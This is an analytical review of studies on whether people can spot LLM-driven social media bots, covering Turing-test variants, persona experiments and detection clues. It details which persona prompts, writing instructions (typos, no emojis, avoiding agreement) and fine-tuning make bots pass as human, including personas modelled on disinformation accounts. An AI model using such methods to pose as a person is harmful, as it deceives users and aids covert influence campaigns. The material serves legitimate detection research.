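The figures look less impressive when compared with random choice. Participants picked three of six writers in each round, so someone choosing at random would have followed the bot half the time. The published percentages imply that about 38% of the treatment group followed it in all three rounds, 30% never did and 32% did so once or twice. Depending on how many in that last group followed it twice, participants followed the bot in 49% to 60% of rounds. The bot was therefore about as popular as the average human participant, or somewhat more popular.

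Following the bot is not evidence that it passed as human either. A participant might have recognised it and followed it anyway because its replies cited news reports and were useful. Proma and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that recognition did not undermine trust, pointing out that the treatment group moved further towards the correct answers than the control group did (0.35 points against 0.10 on the five-point scale). However, they do not compare the people who answered "yes" with those who answered "no", so the published results are also consistent with the bot having mainly influenced participants who never suspected it.

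### Later live experiments with control groups

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) also compared discussions with and without bots. The researchers divided 221 students among nine discussion threads. Three had only human participants, three included AI agents without personas, and three included agents with personas drawn from real Reddit users.

After six minutes in a thread, the students filled in a questionnaire that included a question about whether they believed AI agents had taken part. They could return to the thread over the next four days but did not have to answer again. The question therefore measures suspicion after a first visit, and students who arrived early had fewer comments to judge from. As at Rochester, the question is about the discussion as a whole and does not test whether students could identify the agents.

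Chakraborty and colleagues' main findings concern discussion quality, but one also bears on detection. In the human-only threads, 63% of participants received no reply to anything they wrote. This fell to 27% when AI agents without personas were present and 21% when the agents had personas. Where most comments normally go unanswered, an account that reliably replies may attract suspicion however natural its writing is.

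An experiment without bot accounts also indicates how often people suspect one another. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into live discussion groups of five. Some groups had no AI. In the others, every participant could use one of four writing aids based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts or ready-made replies. Afterwards, participants judged each other member of their group, including whether that person had used AI assistance.

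| Writing aid | Participants who used it at least once | Other users whom participants suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 13.8% |
| Chat assistant | 94.4% | 38.9% |
| Conversation starters | 71.7% | 37.7% |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | 39.1% |
| Ready-made replies | 64.3% | 43.6% |

The 13.8% in the control group is close to a false-alarm rate for individual people. It may include a few correct suspicions, since someone could have broken the rules and used ChatGPT in another window. In the other groups, suspicion of AI was much less common than actual use and did not increase with it. The chat assistant had the most users, but participants suspected AI most often where the tool supplied finished replies. People may notice pasted text more readily than borrowed ideas, though the differences between the four tools are small.

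The gap between the control group and the treatment groups calls for more caution than the gap at Rochester. Møller and colleagues showed each treatment group how to use its AI tool before the discussion began, so those participants had good reason to assume that others had the tool too. The control group saw no such demonstration. Some of the 24 to 30 point rise may therefore reflect what participants knew about the tools rather than the comments they read.

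## Judging posts and threads without taking part

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* that people on social media usually read a bot's exchanges with others instead of talking to it themselves. Reading-only tests reproduce that situation. The largest such test to use whole threads took its posts from the Notre Dame experiment.

### The 1,095-person survey

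Radivojevic and colleagues took the first five replies from each of the 24 Mastodon threads, 120 in all. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Most were American and 414 were over 55, so the sample was far more varied than the Notre Dame students. Each person saw two randomly chosen threads and clicked on every reply that seemed to come from a bot. Replies they didn't click counted as judged human. Participants knew that both bots and humans had written the replies, and they typically spent about six minutes on the whole survey.

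Their answers were right 42% of the time, the same figure as in the live experiment. The scores for men and women, weighted by the number of each, average 42.7%, so Radivojevic and colleagues seem to have dropped the decimals again instead of rounding. They also report a "false negative rate" of 49%.

The 49% makes sense as a share of all judgments, which is also how Radivojevic and colleagues appear to have calculated the 55% in the live experiment. On that reading, about 42.7% of judgments were correct, 49.5% were missed bots and 7.8% were humans wrongly called bots. The 49% cannot be the share of bots that readers missed. To reach the reported accuracy, readers would then have had to mark at least 57% of all replies as bots, but the team reports that both men and women judged most replies to be human.

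Turning these into hit and false-alarm rates requires knowing what share of the 120 replies came from bots. Bots wrote 85% of the replies in the full dataset (2,566 of 3,025), but their share of the earliest replies may have been lower. About 12 students and 30 bots answered each opening item, so bots would have written 71% of the earliest replies if both groups were equally quick. The rates below are calculated for a range of possible shares and do not come from the paper.

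| Share of bots among the replies | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 20% |
| 70% | 29% | 26% |
| 80% | 38% | 39% |
| 85% | 42% | 52% |
| 90% | 45% | 78% |

Whatever share of the replies bots wrote, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by less than five percentage points, even allowing for rounding. If bots wrote 85% of the replies, readers flagged a larger share of the human replies than of the bot replies. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence that people could tell bots from humans by reading single replies. The students in the live experiment did better, showing some skill despite their reluctance to accuse.

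However, the false-alarm rate is based on few human replies. At a bot share of 85% there would be only 18, each judged by about 90 people, so a few stilted ones could raise the rate. The students who wrote the human replies were also playing assigned characters.

### Perfect scores and group differences

Only 54 of the 1,095 participants classified every reply in a thread correctly, and two of them did so for both threads. Radivojevic and colleagues analyse the 54 as a group of successful detectors. But if everyone had tossed a coin for each reply, about 67 people would have got at least one thread entirely right and one person would have got both, so the 54 may have been lucky. Some may have clicked on all five replies in a thread that happened to contain only bots.

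Men were right 44.4% of the time and women 41.1%. The difference is statistically significant on the team's test, which seems to treat all 10,950 judgments as independent although each person made ten of them. Men were also more likely to call a reply a bot, with odds about 27% higher than women's. If bots wrote 80% of the replies, adding that many extra bot labels at random would raise accuracy by about 3.4 points. This would explain the whole difference even if men were no better at recognising bots.

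The age differences are larger:

| Age | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 42.3% |
| 25–34 | 47.2% |
| 35–44 | 42.9% |
| 45–54 | 44.3% |
| Over 55 | 39.8% |

Radivojevic and colleagues write that the age groups did not differ significantly, but age significantly predicts success in their own regression. Age predicts even more strongly whether readers called a reply a bot, with the odds falling by about 1.4% for each year of age. Calling fewer replies bots is enough to lower older readers' scores on a page full of bots.

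### Why the two 42% scores do not match

Radivojevic and colleagues call the agreement between the two scores surprisingly close, but they also note that the errors were distributed differently. The similar scores therefore don't necessarily mean that interacting with bots makes no difference. The first column below uses the counts reconstructed for the live experiment.

| | Mastodon experiment | Survey |
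|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Accounts | Single replies |
| Share of bots | 71% | Probably between 70% and 85% |
| Correct judgments | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Missed bots, as a share of all judgments | 55.0% | About 49.5% |
| Accused humans, as a share of all judgments | 2.6% | About 7.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 52% at most |

Per judgment, survey readers missed fewer bots than the students did but mistook three times as many humans for bots. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy score. The students had higher balanced accuracy, which would be 64% rather than 57% if their forms listed only half the accounts.

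The students had much more to read as well as taking part, so their apparent advantage may not come from participation alone. The dataset contains about 29 replies for each bot account and 13 for each student. The schedule that Radivojevic and colleagues describe for the Mastodon bots suggests far fewer bot replies, with little beyond eight opening replies per account in each round. A student could compare many posts by one account and notice repeated phrases or an implausible volume of writing. A survey participant saw only ten replies, five from each of two threads, and so had little or nothing to compare for any one author. In *SimSpark* (2025), participants more readily recognised simulated users whose social behaviour was unusual, which would be hard to notice from five replies on a survey page.

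The two groups also differed. The students were young, mostly studied technical subjects, and had spent four days on the platform. Any of these differences could have affected their scores. To isolate the effect of interaction, an experimenter would have to compare people who took part in a set of conversations with people who only read the same conversations.

In a Turing test, a person questions an unseen partner by text and decides whether it is human or a machine. Rathi and colleagues gave transcripts of these tests to people who had not taken part. These readers were less accurate than the original questioners and did worse than chance overall. They judged the best-performing version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Because both groups judged the same conversations, this is much better evidence that reading alone puts people at a disadvantage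 than the two 42% scores are. But the transcripts were of one-to-one questioning, which is unlike most exchanges on social media.

Taking part does not guarantee success either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, gives 56% for Llama 3.1 405B and adds that performance dropped sharply without the persona. Interacting can help a questioner, but the benefit may be too small to matter when the model is well instructed.

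### Did the bots' posts make readers uncomfortable?

Radivojevic and colleagues also claimed, based on the survey, that LLM-written posts produce an "uncanny valley". Masahiro Mori, a Japanese engineering professor, proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but feel revulsion when the likeness is close but imperfect. Affinity rises again when a robot becomes indistinguishable from a person, and the valley is the dip in between.

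After each thread, participants rated their comfort with the replies they had marked as bots and, separately, with those they had left as human, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). Comfort was much lower for the supposed bots. The t-statistic, which is the difference divided by its estimated sampling error, was 70.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The order of the questions is a serious problem because participants labelled the replies first, and the question about comfort then referred to their own labels. Someone who dislikes the idea of bots posing as people could give a low rating for that reason, whatever the replies were like. Such dislike is common. Radivojevic and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which 80% of respondents believed that social media bots serve malicious purposes.

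Readers may also have marked a reply and felt uneasy about it because it struck them as odd. Their discomfort would then be a response to the writing, but still not to the fact that a machine wrote it. Since readers could barely tell bots from humans, the proportion of bots among the replies they marked must have been roughly the same as among the replies they left alone, or smaller. A difference in comfort between the two groups therefore cannot be due to one containing more bots.

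Radivojevic and colleagues found the same pattern when they considered only correct identifications (t = 36.7), and a weaker one among the 54 people who made no mistakes in a thread (t = 3.1). Neither result resolves the objection, because when a judgment is correct, the reader's label matches the true author, and nobody can tell which of them affected the rating. Mistakes, such as bots that readers took for humans, could help separate the two effects. But each rating covered all the marked or unmarked replies in a thread at once, so it could mix right and wrong identifications.

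The comfort ratings may also contain an error. The scale started at 1, but the regression tables include a step between 0 and 1, so the data contained zeros, which the paper does not explain. A zero could stand for a question that did not appear, because participants who marked no replies never saw the question about bots. More people probably marked none than marked all five, so including those zeros in the averages would have lowered the rating for supposed bots more than the rating for supposed humans.

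The uncanny valley is a claim about how comfort changes as text becomes more human, so even a reliable difference in comfort would not establish it. Testing it requires texts at several levels of human likeness, from obviously mechanical to indistinguishable from human writing. The idea is reasonable, and Kishnani (2025) also argues in *The Uncanny Valley*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that nearly human text can provoke unease. A better experiment would collect comfort ratings before mentioning bots, then compare the ratings of texts according to whether a person or a bot wrote them.

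Radivojevic and colleagues find the discomfort somewhat reassuring and write that LLMs cannot yet manipulate users completely. The discomfort does not support that conclusion, because unease offers little protection to readers who feel it about the wrong posts, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

### The Collective Turing Test

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognise entire discussions written by an LLM, which give a reader more evidence than a single reply. Participants saw a Reddit post with two conversations side by side, one from Reddit and one artificial, and were asked which was human. They knew that each pair contained one of each, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

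The team made the conversations as similar as possible in everything except their wording:

1. They collected real posts from December 2023 on topics such as food, sport, health and relationships, with the first comments that a Reddit user would have seen.
2. They kept the structure of who replied to whom and replaced each comment with one from GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, the version of Meta's model with 70 billion parameters. Each new comment came from a fresh copy of the model, which received the post and all the artificial comments so far.
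3. They asked the model for about as many words as the original comment had.
4. They gave both versions the same invented usernames and profile pictures, and displayed them in Reddit's page layout.

Bouleimen and colleagues used a fairly elaborate prompt, though they describe their prompting as minimal because they assigned no personas. They instructed the model to include typos, often leave out the final full stop, rarely use emojis and avoid openly agreeing with other users. A bot operator could easily use the same instructions.

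The team ran the test in May 2025. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 1,205 judgments from 203 participants. Participants picked the human conversation over the artificial one 61% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

It is more useful to compare the 39% with the 50% chance level than with the 30% threshold for passing the Turing test that Bouleimen and colleagues use. Turing's figure was a prediction about what machines would achieve after five minutes of questioning, not a pass mark, and participants here questioned nobody. In an earlier test that the paper describes, people correctly identified 59% of conversations written by GPT-3, a much older model. That is almost the same score, but the human conversations in that test came from paid crowdworkers imitating a forum, so the two results are weak evidence about progress between models.

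Participants had to pick one of the two conversations, so a general reluctance to accuse could not lower their scores, as it can when people click on suspected bots. In the standard model of signal detection, 61% correct in such a choice corresponds to a d' of about 0.4. The live Notre Dame experiment gave 0.6 to 0.8, but its participants judged accounts with dozens of posts. The side-by-side format does not produce a separate false-alarm rate, because every mistake about an artificial conversation is also a mistake about a human one. It also gives readers a comparison they would not have on Reddit, where nobody places a known human discussion next to a suspicious one.

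### Model and length

Participants identified the human conversation 66% of the time when the alternative came from GPT-4o, but only 56% of the time when it came from Llama 3 70B. The difference is statistically significant, and Bouleimen and colleagues had expected Llama's conversations to be harder to distinguish. They suggest that this is because Meta's training data probably included more social media conversations and OpenAI had polished GPT-4o for use as an assistant, but the experiment did not test either explanation. With about 600 judgments per model, the 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from roughly 52% to 60%, so participants probably did slightly better than chance with Llama too.

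The team had also expected longer conversations to be easier to judge. Participants saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and a regression that treated length as a number found no significant effect (p = 0.36). The supplement to the journal version of *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same estimate. A second analysis treated each length as a separate category. The success rates below are calculated for a typical participant from that analysis's published coefficients.

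| Comments shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Only the result for eight comments differs significantly from the result for one. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that extra comments at first reveal more of a model's habits, but that readers lose focus when the thread gets too long. That may be right, but the pattern depends heavily on the eight-comment result, and the rates for two, four and six comments barely rise. They also write that performance at 16 comments approaches chance, which fits the Llama conversations but not the GPT-4o ones, where the estimate is 66%.

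More evidence about an account may still help readers, even though conversation length had no clear effect. The longer conversations contained more comments from several supposed users, each comment written separately by a fresh copy of the model. They did not give readers a longer history of any one person, which a suspicious user might check on a real platform. The test also did not cover the common case of one or two bots in an otherwise human thread. Readers might find that harder, because they would have fewer artificial comments to compare and could not notice that everyone in the discussion sounded alike.

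### Tests with other models and kinds of text

GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. Current models are much stronger, but being better at mathematics or programming does not necessarily make a model's Reddit comments sound more human. A bot operator can also fine-tune an older model, which means training it further on examples of the desired writing. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) showed that detection software has more trouble recognising social media posts written by fine-tuned models. A study with human participants confirmed the result. Neither the Mastodon survey nor the Collective Turing Test included fine-tuned models, so both may underestimate what a determined operator could do.

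*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is a larger test that covers more models, but it uses news articles. It collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, using text from six LLMs. Participants rated on a continuous scale whether a human or a machine had written each article. Their ratings of human-written and machine-written articles did not differ significantly, either overall or for any individual model. With only about two judgments per person, the test could have missed a small ability to tell them apart. News articles also follow a house style that leaves little room for slang, jokes or personal stories, so readers may do better with an ordinary social media thread.

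## Which personas and models were mistaken for people

In the live Notre Dame experiment, a bot's persona affected how well students identified it far more than the model that wrote its posts did. F1 scores differed by up to 46 percentage points between personas but by only about 5 between models. A low score means that students seldom caught the bots playing that persona. Radivojevic and colleagues numbered the personas from 1 to 10, and three stand out.

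| Persona | Character | Real-life source | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Freelance journalist, 35, who jokes about influencers and punctuation | "Jenna Abrams", a Russian fake account | 13% |
| 6 | Assertive young woman who writes about climate politics | About 100 fake accounts defending the United Arab Emirates as host of a UN climate summit | 13% |
| 8 | Upbeat influencer who addresses young voters | "John Barron" and "John Miller", pseudonyms of Donald Trump | 59% |

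The Abrams account lasted three years, and CNN, the *New York Times* and local Fox stations picked up some of its invented stories. The accounts behind Persona 6 posted about 30,000 tweets. "John Barron" and "John Miller" were false names Trump used, not social media accounts. He used them to pass on information without attaching his own name, including false claims about his wealth that ended up in the Forbes rich list.

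### How often students caught each persona

The F1 scores can be converted into approximate hit rates. Each persona had three bots in every round, one for each model, so the 36 survey forms give 108 judgments about its bots if every account counted on every form. An F1 score of 13% then corresponds to about eight correct ticks, or a hit rate of 7% to 10%. The Persona 8 bots must have received at least 45 correct ticks, a hit rate of at least 42%. The remaining seven personas average about 24%. If the forms listed only half of the accounts, these rates would roughly double, but the relative differences between personas would stay the same.

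Luck is unlikely to explain such a wide range. If all ten personas had been equally convincing and every judgment independent, the least suspected persona would typically have received about 18 correct ticks and the most suspected about 31. The judgments were not fully independent, because about 12 students judged the same account, so one clumsy bot could have received about 12 ticks. Even so, Persona 8's 45 ticks would have to come from at least four of its nine accounts (three models in three rounds).

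Students also played these personas, and Radivojevic and colleagues included those students in the scores. Because the team assigned personas at random, some probably had more human players than others, which changes the prevalence of bots and therefore F1. The effect is small because students mistook so few people for bots. For a persona with an average number of correct identifications, F1 falls only from 37% to 35% as the number of people mistaken for bots rises from one to eight. These mistakes lower F1, so they cannot explain Persona 8's higher score of 59%.

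It is less clear why Persona 8 was so conspicuous. Its description specifies humorous, optimistic posts from someone with a well-balanced personality, but no age, sex, job or home town. Students may have found a cheerful comment on a war or a disputed election artificial. The vague description may also have left the models with little to write about, although Persona 6 has no job or home town either. Hashtags don't explain it, since the team told both Persona 3 and Persona 8 to avoid them.

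Personas 3 and 6 are both organised women who prefer solitude or small groups, and their descriptions use nearly the same words about foresight and recognising patterns. But Personas 2 and 5 are also women who write about politics and are somewhat practical, and students identified them as bots more often. Because there are only ten personas, and they differ in sex, age, job, subject and temperament all at once, nobody can tell which trait made the difference.

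### Do successful fake accounts make convincing bots?

Radivojevic and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They write that the accounts behind Personas 3 and 6 had a significant impact on society by spreading misinformation, and that personas good at this may also be good at hiding that they are bots.

Persona 8 is the clearest evidence against the idea that personas were harder to detect when their sources had been successful. The team says its source also succeeded in spreading false information, yet students caught its bots more often than any others. They caught Persona 7's bots less often than Persona 8's, even though Persona 7's source, a fake account promoting Kazakhstan's president, attracted heavy criticism and failed in its purpose.

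Seven of the ten personas came from fake accounts or pseudonyms. Persona 1 came from "Melvin Redick" and Persona 2 from "Alice Donovan", both linked to Russian operations. Persona 5 came from "Erica Marsh", a supposed Democrat in Washington whose account Twitter suspended after the *Washington Post* questioned whether she existed. Two personas picked at random would both come from this group 47% of the time, so it is not surprising that the two least suspected personas did.

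There is also little evidence that the campaign Persona 6 was based on succeeded. Radivojevic and colleagues describe its goals and how many accounts and tweets it produced, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

There is little reason to expect a connection, because the bots received a list of character traits but not the Abrams account's followers, its old posts or the judgement of the people who ran it. Persona 8 has even less in common with its source. The persona is an optimistic influencer addressing young voters, while the source was an invented spokesman who boasted about a businessman's fortune.

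### Agents without daily lives or social media habits

*SimSpark* simulates a small, text-only social network in which LLM agents post, like, reply and follow one another. The *SimSpark* team created 20 agents with different ages, professions and lifestyles, then generated a week of activity for each. In the full version, each agent had a simulated daily life, which gave it something to post about, and social media habits, such as how often it posted and how readily it engaged with others. The team also produced a version of the same agents without the daily life and another without the habits. Changing one feature at a time makes the results easier to interpret.

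For comparison, 20 real social media users aged 18 to 28 let the team use two days of their activity. Because the agents produced a reason for every action, the team interviewed the users about why they had posted, liked or replied. The judges saw both the actions and the reasons.

The team recruited 75 people aged 18 to 25, with 25 for each version of the agents. Each person judged ten accounts, five run by real users and five by agents.

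| Version of the agents | Wrong judgments | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 43.34% | 56.66% |
| Without daily life | 31.66% | 68.34% |
| Without social media habits | 32.76% | 67.24% |

The error rates cover all judgments, including real users whom participants took for agents, so 43% is not the share of agents that passed as human. Since half of the accounts were agents, guessing would give an error rate of 50%. If participants favoured neither answer, d', a measure of how well they told agents from real users, was about 0.3 for the full version, 1.0 without daily life and 0.9 without habits.

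The participants' comments help explain the differences. Because the agents had no daily lives or habits, they wrote posts that did not fit their supposed jobs, and their moods changed abruptly. One posted a prayer after a shooting and soon after wrote "Happy coding everyone!". Some agents also posted more than ten times a day, liked many posts and repeated themselves, sometimes word for word. Participants therefore caught these agents largely by comparing several posts from the same account.

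The statistics need some caution. *SimSpark* reports that participants made significantly more errors with the full version than with either of the other versions, based on an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. With 25 people in each group, however, the published test values correspond to p-values of about 0.08 and 0.20, not the reported 0.034 and 0.048. The three error rates are also odd, because one mistake in 250 judgments changes the rate by 0.4 points, yet none of the rates is a multiple of 0.4.

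A rough recalculation, treating the judgments as independent, still supports the main result. Removing daily life lowered the error rate by 3 to 20 percentage points, and removing habits by 2 to 19 (95% confidence intervals). The true uncertainty is greater because the same 20 agents and 20 real users appeared repeatedly.

Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. Participants saw a list of reasons for an account's likes and replies, which social media users never see, and a reason written by an LLM may sound different from one given in an interview. The agents' personas also covered several age groups while the real users were all young, so a post about an older person's life could have revealed that its author was an agent.

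### Persona prompts and the choice of model

In Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test, a persona made the same models more convincing. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, who played 1,023 games after exclusions, and randomly assigned the bots each questioner met. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games against real people and Llama 3.1 405B won 38% when told only to convince the questioner that they were human. When told to play a young introvert familiar with internet culture, they won 73% and 56%. This persona had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts, and its instructions covered writing style as well as character. The experiment shows that a well-chosen prompt can make a model much more convincing in a five-minute chat, but it does not show which kind of character is most convincing or how the persona would do in a public thread.

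Those results also complicate the Notre Dame finding that the model hardly matters. The two models did about equally well without a persona, but GPT-4.5 gained twice as much from having one. Llama beat the real person in 65% of games with Prolific workers but only 45% with undergraduates. The undergraduates were matched with fellow students and may have noticed when a partner did not know the campus.

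Detection by software produces yet another ranking of the models. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used nine openly available models to write one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on equal numbers of human and artificial replies. When the models were given a description of the user they were imitating, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model.

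The classifier was less accurate on versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Pagan and colleagues suggest that this training leaves a recognisable style. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did no better than much smaller models. Most of the other models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

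Persona descriptions made almost no difference to this classifier, and sometimes made the replies slightly easier to detect. This may differ from the Turing test result partly because Pagan and colleagues used prompts that summarized real users' interests and ways of communicating. But a persona may also change the features that people notice without changing the small regularities that a classifier detects. If so, neither result can substitute for the other, and a model's rank on a detection program is a poor guide to whether people will suspect it.

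### What people said gave the bots away

The Notre Dame students said they had picked accounts that kept using a similar, rigid structure with perfect grammar. They also mentioned excessive emojis and hashtags, odd word choices and strange analogies. Radivojevic and colleagues did not count how often each reason came up or compare the reasons with the students' accuracy.

In the later survey of 1,095 readers, an algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together in the comments, and GPT-4o named the groups. One of the two resulting broad themes covered emotion and personal experience, and the other covered grammar, tone, punctuation, formality, emojis and hashtags. A human check of a tenth of the comments agreed with the classification 94% of the time. The themes show what readers paid attention to but not what they concluded from it, since a comment containing "emotion" could mean that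 a post had too little feeling or too much.

According to Bouleimen and colleagues, readers in the Collective Turing Test noticed that artificial conversations avoided controversy and took neutral positions. Readers also found them lacking in authenticity, emotional nuance and personal stories.

In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school students played a game in which they voted out players they took for AI. They also cited repetition as a sign of AI, and complained that the AI players talked only about what the students had told them. One student found the AI players suspicious because they were "yelling out our hobbies". The students were therefore suspicious of too much personal detail, whereas the Collective Turing Test readers had complained of too little.

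Emojis made accounts look like bots to the Notre Dame students, but some *SimSpark* participants said emojis had helped agents pass as real users. In the Turing test, some questioners chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. ELIZA won 23% of its games, about the same share as GPT-4o without a persona.

### Whether the clues were accurate

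Repetition is the best-supported sign that an account is run by an LLM. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) measured how closely an account's posts resembled one another on Chirper, a social network for LLM accounts. The average similarity was 0.453 for the LLM accounts, 0.321 for human accounts and 0.305 for older kinds of bot. But people can notice repetition without concluding that an account is an AI. In *Who are you?* (2026), where an AI system imitated particular people, six of the 20 participants noticed repetitive phrasing, but 14 reported no suspicion that any player was an AI.

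Good grammar is a riskier clue because many people write correctly. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, a common mistake was to vote out classmates for correct spelling, capital letters and grammar. Writing style can also make an AI seem human. Of the seven participants in *Who are you?* who picked the AI over the real person in one round, five said they had relied on writing style, which the system was designed to copy.

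Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, directly measured emotion, politeness, hashtags and first-person language. They used GPT-4.1-mini to generate 77,037 tweets about a fictitious song contest, then compared these with figures from about 5 billion real tweets by 200 million X users, whom earlier research had classified as bots or humans.

| Average per post | LLM bots | Other bots on X | Humans on X |
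|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The LLM bots used almost no emotional or abusive language, which fits the complaints about neutral, unemotional posts. But the figure for positive words, one in more than 300 posts, is suspiciously low given that many of the bots were playing fans of a singer. The numbers also changed a lot when Ng and Carley altered the instructions, so they apply only to this particular set of bots.

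Pagan and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and real conversations. A score for toxicity (insulting or hostile language) was among the features that best separated human from artificial replies on all three platforms, and expressions of positive emotion also differed. The researchers tried several ways of making the artificial replies more humanlike, which removed many other differences, but emotional tone still strongly distinguished them from human replies.

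A difference in averages can still be nearly useless for judging a single post. In Ng and Carley's figures, human posts averaged 0.09 abusive words, so at most 9% of them contained one. Suppose half of the posts a reader sees come from these bots. A post with an abusive word would almost certainly be human, but a post without one would have only a 52% chance of coming from a bot, so a reader who treats politeness as a sign of AI would accuse nearly as many people as bots.

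The evidence that hashtags are a general sign of a bot is weak. Ng and Carley's bots used about four times as many hashtags as humans did, but their instructions had asked for hashtags, so the difference may not hold for other bots. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, hashtag and emoji counts also helped a classifier identify artificial replies on X, but the ranking of features by importance doesn't show whether those replies contained more or fewer of them than human replies. Both features became less important on X after the researchers adjusted the models, and other features, especially average word length, took their place.

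None of these studies counted personal stories, so it is unclear whether a lack of them is a good clue that an account is a bot. The LLM bots used nearly twice as many first-person pronouns as humans did, but counting pronouns is a poor substitute for counting stories, because a bot can write "I think" in every post without telling one.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between the clues people use and who is actually an AI. The researchers placed undisclosed AI agents in online groups that worked together by text on analytical, creative and ethical tasks. The 786 participants made 1,572 judgments about their teammates and did no better than chance. They relied on how quickly a teammate answered, how fluently the teammate wrote and whether the teammate seemed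 scripted, but these clues were only weakly related to who was an AI. Software could identify the agents very accurately from other differences in the conversations, so at least in these groups, people failed because they paid attention to the wrong signs.

In the Turing test, the reasons questioners gave for their verdicts were most often about writing style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Jones and Bergen found that verdicts were most accurate when questioners cited how a partner handled questions, or judged a partner to be human because the partner did not know something. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. These are correlations, since questioners were not assigned particular clues, and more perceptive people may have given different reasons. The more accurate reasons also depended on asking a question and getting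 an answer, which most people scrolling past a social media post don't do.

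## Whether the results hold on real platforms

The detection experiments differ from ordinary social media in at least seven ways that could change how often people spot LLM bots. Some probably make people look worse at the task than they are in daily life, and others make them look better.

| In the experiments | On real platforms | Likely effect of the real condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
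| Participants know that bots are or may be present | Users usually get no warning | Fewer suspicions, both right and wrong | Mostly argued |
| Bots can be a large share of the accounts (71% at Notre Dame) | The share is unknown and probably much lower | More of the accusations fall on humans | Arithmetic |
| Profiles are bare (Notre Dame) | Profiles show photographs, history and contacts | Unclear | Partly studied |
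| Humans play assigned characters (Notre Dame) | People write as themselves | Easier detection | Argued |
| Contact lasts from minutes to a few days | Contact ranges from a single reply to many years | Easier detection of familiar accounts | Partly studied |
| Participants read for a study, often for pay | Users skim | Harder detection | Argued |
| Models date from 2023 and 2024 | Operators can use newer ones | Harder detection | Partly studied |

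### Measured effects and plausible ones

Participants at Notre Dame and Rochester all knew that bots were or might be present, so neither experiment can show how the warning affected detection. In the follow-up study by Kenny and colleagues, a warning alone did not improve detection, which suggests that warnings do little to help people tell bots from humans. Warnings may still make people more likely to suspect that an account is a bot. At Rochester, 22% of the participants who met no bot reported feeling that they had interacted with bots. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) also cautions, citing earlier research, that telling people about social bots in advance may strengthen their existing biases. If warnings do raise suspicion, unwarned users would accuse fewer people and catch fewer bots, but this is only an inference.

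A full profile gives readers more evidence to examine, some of which the operator may have faked. The Twitter bots that Yang and Menczer studied posted selfies stolen from other sites, and most had a written biography and an account more than seven years old. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily identify these accounts as bots when inspecting them one at a time. The bots were easier to recognise as a group because they followed one another and linked to the same websites. The bare profiles at Notre Dame therefore lacked some useful evidence, mainly about connections between accounts, but also some misleading evidence.

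The students at Notre Dame wrote from a bot's prompt, which probably made them harder to tell from bots than people writing as themselves. But this role-playing is unlikely to fully explain the low scores there, because participants also did poorly in tests that used genuine human posts. In the Collective Turing Test, participants picked the real Reddit conversation 61% of the time. When *SimSpark* mixed real users with its most elaborate agents, 43% of participants' judgments were wrong.

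Following an account for longer should make it easier to tell whether an LLM runs it, because repetition, the best-supported sign of an LLM account, shows only across several posts. Participants caught the weaker *SimSpark* agents largely by noticing repetition. But users who follow an account for months seldom find out whether their suspicions were right, and without that feedback they may learn little. Much of the contact on large platforms is also with strangers, whom a reader encounters in only one reply.

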